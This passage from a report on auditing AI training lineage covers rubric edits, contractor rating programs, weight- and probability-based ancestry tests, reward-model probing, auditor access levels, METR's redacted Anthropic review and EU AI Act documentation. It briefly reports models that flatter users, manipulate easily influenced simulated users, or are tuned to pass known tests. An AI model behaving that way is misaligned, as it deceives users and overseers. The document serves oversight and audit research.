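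A change to an AI judge's rubric is easier to miss than a change to human annotators' instructions. Staff have to explain a new rule to annotators, which usually leaves a record in emails or slides. With an AI judge, an engineer can edit one sentence of the rubric and relabel a million comparisons overnight. If the company keeps old versions of the rubric, an auditor can have the judge label the same 1,000 comparisons under each version and count the labels that change. This measures the effect of the edit but doesn't explain why the engineer made it.

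### What Project Lily's contractors look for

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Leaked internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists more of the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the prompt and look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and "AI-speak". ChatGPT can write that it found information, but it can't write "as a chef, I like to..." or claim to know what an experience is like. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy.

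None of these criteria rewards long conversations, return visits or invitations to continue. The rule against sycophancy discourages a trait that engagement metrics may favour. So the reporting is not evidence that OpenAI uses these contractors to make ChatGPT more engaging.

Usage results could still have influenced the rules indirectly. One reviewer said the rules constantly change and often conflict, according to Tech Times UK. A rule against emojis would read the same whether it came from user complaints, an A/B test or a manager's taste. To trace a rule's origin, an auditor would need every dated version of the guidelines and the evidence staff considered for each change.

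It is also unclear how OpenAI uses the ratings. Cox describes the contractors as training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK describes their work as part of OpenAI's evaluation process. If the ratings train a reward model, they affect the weights by the label route. If they only help staff compare versions, they affect which version OpenAI releases. OpenAI could be using them for both purposes.

Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A reviewer might rate a reply highly because it suits the user's hobbies, so an auditor with only the conversation and the rating couldn't always tell why the reviewer liked it.

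OpenAI's reported replies concern privacy. The company says it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, and acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading them about privacy.

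### Outside vendors

Meta hires some of its chat reviewers through two outside platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reports that a Meta contractor project called Omni aimed to increase engagement in AI Studio. Omni may be the project behind the Alignerr guidelines on unprompted messages, which named user retention as a purpose. An auditor at Meta might find only the contractors' finished work, because the guidelines that state its purpose are on Alignerr's computers.

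Sometimes there are more firms between the AI company and the contractors. Futurism describes Surge AI as a middleman that hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. In an arrangement like this, the AI company knows why it ordered the work, the middleman may hold the instructions, and the subsidiary knows who did the work. An AI company can keep these records together by requiring vendors to deliver the dated instructions along with the ratings.

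### Spoken decisions and renamed metrics

Suppose a manager opens a retention chart and half an hour later tells an engineer in the corridor to "go with the warmer one". The logs record the manager opening the chart and the engineer later changing the configuration, but only those two people know that the chart led to the change.

A metric can also reach a launch record under another name. Suppose a company computes a "quality score" as

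quality = 0.6 × task success + 0.4 × day-7 return

| Model | Task success | Day-7 return | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.640 |
| B | 78% | 46% | 0.652 |

The company releases model B, citing its higher quality score. The stated reason is true, but model A completed more tasks. An auditor who opens the formula can see that it includes the return rate and recalculate the score without it.

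The formula is less helpful if analysts derived it from past data. They might look for the combination of ratings, copied text and follow-up questions that best predicts whether users come back, then call that combination "quality". The formula would not include a return rate, even though retention determined every weight in it, so the auditor would need the analysis that produced the weights.

### Can the weights show where a model came from?

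If a company has lost the record of which model it started from, a hash of the released file can't identify that model, because further training changes the hash. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that compares two models' weights to determine whether they share an ancestor. It works without the training data and without running the models.

Most language models are built from a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to whatever it receives. In the simplest case, two grids of weights, called W_in and W_out, produce the correction. Multiplying them gives one square grid per block:

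M = W_out × W_in

Training tends to give M large diagonal entries with the same sign, even in independently trained models, so this pattern isn't evidence of shared ancestry. The test therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry and calls the resulting grid R. It measures the similarity between two models' R grids by their cosine, which is 1 if the grids have the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Here is an invented example with two-by-two grids.

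| Model | M, row by row | R, row by row | Similarity of M to the original's | Similarity of R to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−3, 1), (0, −1) | (−1, 1), (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned copy | (−3.1, 1), (0.1, −0.9) | (−1.1, 1), (0.1, 1.1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent model | (−1.5, 1), (1, −2.5) | (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Without the subtraction, the independent model appears related. This false similarity is much smaller in real models. In tests on small versions of GPT-2, it averaged 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after.

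The lineage score is the average similarity of R across all the blocks. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score between the reference model and a set of independently trained models. Thakur and Khoury tried it on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Among ten public models, the test also correctly distinguished the three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from the seven others. Reordering or rescaling a copy's weights, which can disguise it without changing its output, left the score unchanged.

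These results are strong, but the guarantee depends on how many independent models are available for comparison. With n such models, the chance of wrongly calling an unrelated model related is at most 1/(n + 1), so with seven models, the test can only guarantee that this chance is no more than one in eight. The test also needs the weights of both models, and the two models must have the same number of blocks and the same width.

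An auditor could use the test to check, for example, whether the earliest version of Meta's characters shares an ancestor with Llama 3.1. The test doesn't show which model came first, and a positive result wouldn't show whether Meta started from the released model or from an unreleased checkpoint of it.

The test treats a distilled student that starts from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. It would therefore classify Model 2 in the earlier example as unrelated to Model 1, even though Model 2 learned from Model 1 to make offers. The test can show that a company reused a model's weights, but not that it trained another model on that model's answers.

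### Can a model's probabilities reveal its parent?

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use a different method that does show direction. It measures the probability each model assigns to a given text, without using the model's weights. Some companies let outside users look up these probabilities through an API.

Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models later derived from that model tend to inherit the change. Suppose an auditor has three models and knows that their developers used legal summaries and poems for fine-tuning. The table gives the average logarithm of the probability each model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). Values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

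| Model | Legal summaries | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| P | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| C | −1.4 | −1.9 |

C fits poems better than P does and fits legal summaries equally well, so one round of fine-tuning on poems could have turned P into C. Compared with Base, C has improved on both kinds of text, which suggests that Base is an earlier ancestor. C is unlikely to be P's parent, because the fit to poems would have had to get worse from C to P. The method scores every possible parent-child pair in this way, then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

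Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees, built from three base models and seven fine-tuning tasks. Using the actual training examples, it identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with 13% to 17% for random guessing. The researchers also gave it the root of each tree, all the models in the tree and a full list of tasks. An auditor who is missing some models or doesn't know all the tasks would probably do worse.

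The method could be useful when a company has paid a vendor to fine-tune a model and can use the result only through an API. The company could check whether the vendor started from the agreed model and whether later updates descend from it too.

Neither ancestry test can detect a product metric, because both check only whether models are related. If Larkmoor's eight finalists all started from the same base model, the weight test should find them all related. It should give the same result if Larkmoor had released candidate C instead of F, so it can't show that retention influenced that choice.

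An auditor could look for a data filter in the probabilities a model assigns to text. A model fine-tuned only on conversations of ten turns or more might assign unusually high probabilities to those conversations. But Ogawa and colleagues tested separate tasks, and long and short conversations on one app are probably harder to tell apart. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the engineers preferred long conversations because they kept users engaged or because they contained more detailed problems.

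### What does a reward model prefer?

If a company has saved its reward model, an auditor can test directly what it scores higher. The auditor takes an answer, makes a copy that differs in one respect, and compares the two scores. To test whether the model gives higher scores to answers that invite more conversation, the auditor might add "Would you like to talk more about this?" to the end of the copy.

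The extra sentence also makes the answer longer, and reward models sometimes favour length. The auditor therefore needs a third copy, ending with a neutral sentence of the same length. Suppose Larkmoor's auditor does this for 500 answers and finds that the neutral sentence raises R9's score by an average of 0.1 and the invitation by 0.5. The invitation itself is then worth about 0.4. In a reward model trained on comparisons, a score difference Δ corresponds to a predicted preference of

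1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 0.4, R9 predicts that people would choose the answer with the invitation over the one with the neutral sentence about 60% of the time. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 across answers, an average over 500 of them would typically vary by only about 0.045 by chance, so 0.4 is a clear preference.

That preference may be reasonable, since someone planning a funeral may welcome an offer to help with the next step. The auditor should repeat the test on prompts where the user has clearly finished, such as "Thanks, that's all I needed." If R9 still favours the invitation there, helpfulness is a less convincing explanation. Testing several wordings of the invitation would show whether R9 favours invitations in general or just one phrase.

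A positive result doesn't show where the preference came from. R9 could have learned it from users' choices, from annotators' tastes, from a line in the guidelines, or from answers written by an earlier model. Saved copies of older reward models can narrow down the source. If R8 doesn't have the preference, the auditor can look at what changed between R8 and R9. A removal test can measure how much each group of labels contributed.

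A negative result is also limited evidence. Meta's heart-trained versions learned to say goodbye rather than ask more questions, so an auditor who had tested P[Love] only for a preference for invitations might have concluded that user reactions had no effect. The auditor should also read the responses that a reward model scores highest, looking for habits that nobody thought to test for. No test of R9 would reveal that Larkmoor used return rates to choose candidate F, because the company made that choice after it had finished using R9.

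### Can a company prove how it trained a model?

A content hash can show that a dataset hasn't changed, but not that a company used it to train a particular model. A cryptographic proof of training is meant to establish that connection. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a way to do this when a company adapts a public model by training a small set of additional weights. The general procedure is:

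1. The company publishes a commitment, which is a code like a hash that fixes the dataset without revealing it.
2. It declares the starting model and the training rules, such as the largest share of examples that may come from any one source.
3. It trains the model and produces a mathematical proof that the final weights follow from the committed data under those rules.
4. An outsider checks the proof without seeing the data, which is why it is called a zero-knowledge proof.

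These proofs avoid the rounding differences between training runs by using a form of arithmetic that an outsider can check exactly. The company has to plan for them in advance. Thakur and Khoury point out that an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, requires transcripts from the training run, which already released models don't have.

If Larkmoor could produce such a proof for R9, it would show that R9 came from the 400,000 comparisons in the committed file and that Larkmoor hadn't secretly added another 100,000. But the proof would still be valid even though Larkmoor had discarded 22,000 of its users' choices before making that file. If Larkmoor had committed to the unfiltered data and declared the filter as one of the rules, the proof would cover it too. It still couldn't show whether staff added the filter to remove careless clicks or to favour people who kept talking.

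A proof also covers only the training run it describes. Larkmoor could prove that it trained each of its eight finalists honestly, then release whichever one users returned to most.

### What only records and witnesses can supply

Each kind of break leaves a different amount for a test to work with.

| Break in the trail | What a test can add | What still needs a record or a witness |
|---|---|---|
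| Training on an earlier model's answers | Similar habits in both models, which are suggestive but not conclusive | Which model wrote the answers, and what had shaped it |
| Rewritten guidelines or rubric | How many labels change between the old and new versions | What prompted the change |
| Work done by a vendor | Whether a delivered model probably came from the agreed one | The instructions the vendor gave, and who asked for them |
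| Decision made in conversation | Whether the versions behave differently | Which reasons people discussed |
| Renamed or composite metric | Whether a different model wins without one component | Why staff chose the components and weights |

The tests are most useful for checking specific claims. If a company says it trained a model from scratch, a high lineage score with an older model is strong evidence against that claim. If it says invitations don't affect its reward model's scores, a test on 500 pairs of answers can show that they do. But if it says it raised the weight on warmth because users had complained about coldness, the model's parameters can't confirm or refute that this was the reason.

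The best evidence of why a decision was made is a document from the time, such as a meeting note, a message or a draft of the guidelines with margin comments. Without one, the auditor has to ask the people involved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes "employee discussions and attestation" in its protocols for outside assessors, who evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Similar discussions could cover launch decisions.

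Employees' memories of a decision become even less reliable once they have read the company's public explanation. An auditor can get slightly more reliable accounts by interviewing people separately, asking what they remember before showing them the retention chart, and asking what they would have done if the return rates had been equal. If the manager remembers basing the decision on return rates and the engineer remembers a complaint about tone, the auditor should report both accounts and treat the link between return rates and the decision as unconfirmed.

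## What access does an auditor need?

Larkmoor's auditor found the reason for the extra weight on warmth in an internal message and used a saved dashboard to measure how return rates affected the launch. Someone with only a Lark account could not have done either. The auditor and the company have to agree beforehand on what the auditor may open, and that agreement largely determines which arrows the audit can confirm.

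### Eight kinds of access

The table takes eight kinds of access one at a time and applies each to Larkmoor.

| Access | What it can confirm alone | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Arrows the company has admitted, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings | Arrows the company hasn't mentioned |
| Queries to the chat model | No arrows, only habits such as warmth | Where any habit came from |
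| Queries to the reward model | That R9 scores warmer answers higher | Whether R9 learned this from users, and any decision that didn't involve R9 |
| Datasets and run logs | Users' choices and follow-on messages to R9, R9 to candidate F, and the date the weight on warmth changed | Why staff changed the weight, and why they released F |
| Experiment platform and dashboards | Which candidates had the best return and thumbs-up rates, and which one the launch formula favoured | Whether staff followed the formula, and anything that happened in training |
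| Internal messages | Return rates to the weight on warmth, because somebody sent the chart | Spoken decisions, and whether a run really used the file that a message mentions |
| Interviews | No arrows without other evidence, though staff can point the auditor to any of them | Details that staff have forgotten or never knew |
| Compute for re-runs | How much difference a known arrow made | Arrows nobody has found, and anyone's reasons |

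An auditor usually needs several of these kinds of access to trace one route. Datasets and run logs are enough to trace most of the label and data-selection routes. Tracing the settings route also requires messages or interviews, and tracing the model-selection route requires access to the experiment platform and a record of the launch decision.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists 37 kinds of access in six categories, including checkpoint histories, approval emails, decision logs and dashboards that show how a model behaves in production. The list is about safety and security and is not presented as complete. It has no entry for reward models or for A/B tests of user behaviour, so if an auditor copied it into a contract, the company might not have agreed to hand over its retention results. A contract for a lineage audit should name both reward models and A/B tests.

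### Why can't queries to the chat model establish a route?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, and grey-box access adds only some of these. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documentation and internal test results. At the time, most outside audits of proprietary models had been black-box.

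They give several reasons why queries aren't enough. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, an auditor can't tell the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the model to pass them. These arguments are mainly about finding faults. A lineage audit has the further problem that queries can make a habit obvious without showing where it came from.

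Suppose that Lark ends 30% of its replies with an offer of more help. Any of these histories could explain it:

- A reward model learned to predict whether users would return (label route).
- Engineers fine-tuned Lark only on long conversations (data-selection route).
- An engineer raised the weight on warmth after seeing a retention chart (settings route).
- Staff released the candidate with the best return rate, and it happened to make offers (model-selection route).
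- Paid annotators liked offers of help, and no product metric was involved.

Bayes' rule gives the value of Lark's replies as evidence for a route:

odds after = odds before × P(replies | route) / P(replies | no metric)

A released model's habits are slight evidence of how staff chose it from the finished candidates. Their choice doesn't change any candidate's weights, but it does change which one users get. Suppose a company choosing by return rate would release a candidate with a particular habit 60% of the time, and a company choosing by helpfulness would do so 50% of the time. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so an auditor who starts at even odds and finds the habit should put the chance that the company chose by return rate at about 55%. More queries might reveal other habits that go with high return rates, but they can't show why staff chose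 this candidate, because it would give the same replies whatever the reason.

In the other three routes, the metric may have changed the model's weights, so the replies can be somewhat stronger evidence. Suppose that 80% of models trained on user reactions have the habit, and 50% of other models do. An auditor who started at even odds and then saw the habit would put the chance of such training at 62%. That is a good reason to ask for the training records, but it doesn't establish which route the metric took. These percentages are invented, and an auditor would rarely have real ones.

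Asking Lark how Larkmoor trained it wouldn't help much either. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their answers tend not to match how the models reached them. Lark would have information about a launch meeting only if its training text or instructions included an account of it.

Access to a model's weights gives an auditor a better view of its behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal state whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of sample replies. But even full white-box access doesn't include the training data or the reasons for design choices. Casper and colleagues put those under outside-the-box access, which a lineage audit mostly needs.

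Queries are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Larkmoor's auditor could use queries to check whether the warmth that R9 rewards appears in the replies users get. If it doesn't, users' choices may influence R9 without having an important effect on those replies.

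### Which level of assurance would the audit need?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. It includes addiction to AI among the risks auditors should cover, so an audit of engagement metrics fits its scope. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access added at this level | Rough cost | What a lineage auditor could do |
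|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints, some key staff, and the company's written statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Compare how flattering the candidates are, but take the company's word for how it trained them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, decision records, and interviews that include product staff | $1 million or more | Confirm particular arrows |
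| AAL-3, high | Several years | Training data, full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Support a claim that no other metric reached the model |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Detect deliberate forgery |

To confirm particular arrows, a lineage auditor would need roughly AAL-2 access, plus the reward models, the A/B results for all candidates and a search of relevant messages. With that access, an auditor could check all five of Larkmoor's arrows. *Frontier AI Auditing* expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors first invested in protecting confidential material and standardising their methods.

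A claim that no metric influenced the model is harder to support. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can follow any lead, and they use records of computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. In a lineage audit, those records wouldn't be enough, and the authority to examine any decision would matter more, because choosing between finished checkpoints requires no training and filtering a dataset requires very little computing.

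AAL-3 also gives auditors continuous access to internal messages, but only those about safety and security. A message about warmth and day-7 return might not qualify, so the contract would have to explicitly cover messages about product decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 at the earliest.

### What did METR see at Anthropic?

A 2026 review at Anthropic shows how much internal data a company will let outsiders see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

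METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was offered the chance. It worked from records and interviews, much as a lineage auditor would. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, which outsiders can't learn from public launches.

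In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have been surprising. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

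During the review, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis but can require some redactions.

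### What do readers lose when a company redacts the evidence?

Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of the reasoning behind its main conclusion, so they have to decide whether METR was competent and independent, and whether it saw enough. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

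METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Without those rights, a heavily edited report could look complete. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Readers can therefore come much closer to judging that report's argument on its merits.

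Access to private documents can also correct a misleading public impression. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

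Larkmoor could create a similar impression by truthfully announcing that helpfulness was the largest factor in its choice of Lark 5. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.5 in the launch formula and day-7 return had 0.3, but candidate C would have won if the formula had left out day-7 return. If Larkmoor redacted the scores, readers would have only the auditor's word that return rates changed the result.

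Redaction could do more damage in a lineage audit than it did in METR's. Outsiders can compare METR's estimate with public benchmark scores for released models, but they have no public figures to compare with the return rates of rejected candidates. The auditor should therefore settle in advance which facts the company can't redact. These might include the existence of each arrow, the kind of evidence behind it and whether anyone measured its effect.

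### Companies' objections and the cost of each remedy

A company can raise serious objections to this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* and Casper and colleagues describe ways to address many of them, but most of these reduce how much the auditor can check.

Chat logs can contain private details such as a diagnosis or a home address, so a company can provide a pseudonymised sample, in which codes replace names and account numbers. If each person keeps the same code, the auditor can still follow return visits. But a sample can miss small groups. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who were easy to influence. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), while a sample of 1,000 would include about 20. The auditor should make the random selection, because company staff could leave out awkward cases.

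Text can identify people even without their names, so a company may want to withhold conversations about health or relationships from the auditor. That would protect the users who have most to lose from exposure, but it could also exclude the conversations in which people depend most on the assistant. The auditor could ask for message counts and reactions from those conversations without the text.

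A company can protect trade secrets by having the auditor read documents on a company computer in a secure room at its offices. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the "clean team" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. However, an auditor who can't take copies may be unable to use their own software or let a colleague check the work later. The company may also be able to see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects.

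Leaks are a real risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Its ordinary precautions include six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models (METR, 2026). Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

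Alternatively, company staff can run the auditor's queries while the auditor watches. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor develops tests on mock data, then submits them to run on the real data. The auditor never handles the logs, but has to trust that the query ran on the complete table. Totals from another system provide a partial check. If Larkmoor's experiment platform assigned 50,000 users to candidate F and the query finds only 46,000, staff have to explain the missing 4,000. But the totals would still match if staff had removed the same users from both systems.

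Company-written summaries save staff time and reveal less, but they can hide weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised an internal survey on the use of its models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey's results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. An auditor who receives a chart of return rates should ask how many users it covers and see the query that produced it.

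Legal exposure is harder to reduce. A frank message about why staff chose a model could help someone suing the company, and privacy or export rules may limit who can see certain files. A nondisclosure agreement and agreed redaction rules reduce the risk of publication, though they may not keep documents out of court. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses safe harbours, which reduce penalties for companies that find a violation through auditing, report it promptly and fix it. Staff may be less candid if company lawyers attend interviews, so the auditor should report when lawyers were present.

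Staff time is probably the easiest objection to answer. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks of its own staff's time, but only about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. If each interview took two hours of an employee's time, the total would be about 30 hours, plus the time needed to find and explain the data. Read-only accounts would let an auditor search records without asking an employee for each one. Re-runs are more expensive, but without them the effect of some arrows remains unmeasured.

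Sometimes a company will refuse all access, and the auditor can do little unless the law requires the company to provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification. In a lineage audit, that inference should be modest. If Larkmoor refused to show its return rates, the auditor could decline to accept its claim that they played no part in the launch decision, but couldn't conclude that they were the deciding factor.

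### Who should do the audit?

The more evidence a company withholds from the public, the more readers depend on the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* says lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, and audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, which may be difficult here with so few leading AI companies. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and public disclosure of financial ties.

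An auditor's payment must not depend on the findings, but that isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that the field move away from having companies pay their own auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says several AI companies have given it access and tokens for its work.

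An unpaid reviewer can still depend on the company for access. If Anthropic disliked a report, it might share less next time, and METR can't get that information elsewhere. METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't softened its conclusions. A contract that guarantees access for several years would reduce the pressure, as would letting a second auditor read the unredacted report.

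A lineage audit raises its own conflicts of interest. A firm that supplied a company's annotators shouldn't audit the labels they produced, and a firm that sells A/B testing software has a reason to defend its client's tests. The company's own audit team could prepare the records, but *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't consider such teams independent enough to provide credible assurance. Former employees know where the records are and which meetings mattered. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let recent former employees work on narrow technical questions under an outside lead auditor if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts.

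## Who can compel a company to hand over these records?

METR could read Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it. Regulators and courts can demand records without a company's consent, but only those that fall within their legal purpose. Existing powers cover training methods and data fairly well, but regulators and courts can obtain records of launch decisions mainly through investigations and lawsuits.

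### What must a company document under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, in the European Union. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of this documentation, which include "what the model is designed to optimise for".

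| Route | What Annex XI and Article 53 require | What a company might still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the type and provenance of the data | The rule that turned users' behaviour into labels |
| Data selection | How the company obtained and selected the data, and how it cleaned and filtered them | The usage result that prompted a filter |
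| Settings | The key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | A changed reward weight that the company doesn't consider "key" |
| Model selection | The testing process and the results of the model's evaluation | The rejected candidates, and why staff chose the winner |

At Larkmoor, the invented company from the worked audit, the documentation should describe the reward signals for helpfulness, safety and warmth, and how Larkmoor chose the comparisons that trained its reward model, R9. It is less certain to cover the doubled weight on warmth. If Larkmoor treats the doubling as a key design choice, the documentation should explain that an analysis of return rates led to the change. If Larkmoor treats it as routine tuning, the documentation might contain only the new weight, or nothing about it.

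These duties don't mention A/B tests or launch decisions. A regulator could argue that an A/B test is part of the "testing process", and Larkmoor could reply that it was product research on finished models. The argument for disclosure is stronger for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. Developers of these models must also describe their evaluation criteria and metrics, and how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. But a company could describe every evaluation of the released model without revealing that it had used return rates to choose that model from eight candidates.

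The AI Office can ask for more than the standard file, because Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. If Larkmoor stated in its documentation that it designed Lark only to be helpful, the AI Office could reasonably ask for the launch formula, which gave day-7 return a weight of 0.3, to check that statement. It would have a weaker case for requesting the formula if it were only curious about engagement.

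If documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including source code. Such an evaluation might show that Lark is unusually warm, but the source code doesn't contain the reasons given at the launch meeting.

The documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released and withdrew HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, before any of these duties applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on a particular article should check the latest consolidated text.

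Smaller companies may not have these duties, even if they train heavily on user reactions. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. A company that downloads an open model for its companion app and trains it to get more heart reactions from users would therefore probably not need an Annex XI file for that training.

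### What does the EU's public summary reveal about user data?

Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used for training. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The summary covers all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. In its section on user data, the company states whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with the model, and whether it used data from its other products.

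A "yes" shows only that users contributed something. A company would give that answer whether it trained on the text of users' questions or rewarded its model whenever a user came back the next day. The template has no field for the reward signals, their weights or the formula for any metric.

"No" could also be misleading. Users' choices between two answers trained R9, and R9's scores then trained Lark. The template's purpose extends to alignment, which suggests that those choices belong in Lark's summary, but a company might argue that they were data for a different model. An auditor should ask how the company interpreted the question before relying on the answer.

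The section on synthetic data may be more useful for tracing habits that one model picked up from another, because companies are asked to name the publicly available models that generated their training data. If Model 2 learned from Model 1's answers, an auditor could find Model 1 named in the summary, but not the usage logs that shaped Model 1.

### What has the Federal Trade Commission asked for?

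The United States has no general federal counterpart to Annex XI, so much of the pressure on companies comes from consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to answer questions for a study without first accusing them of breaking the law.

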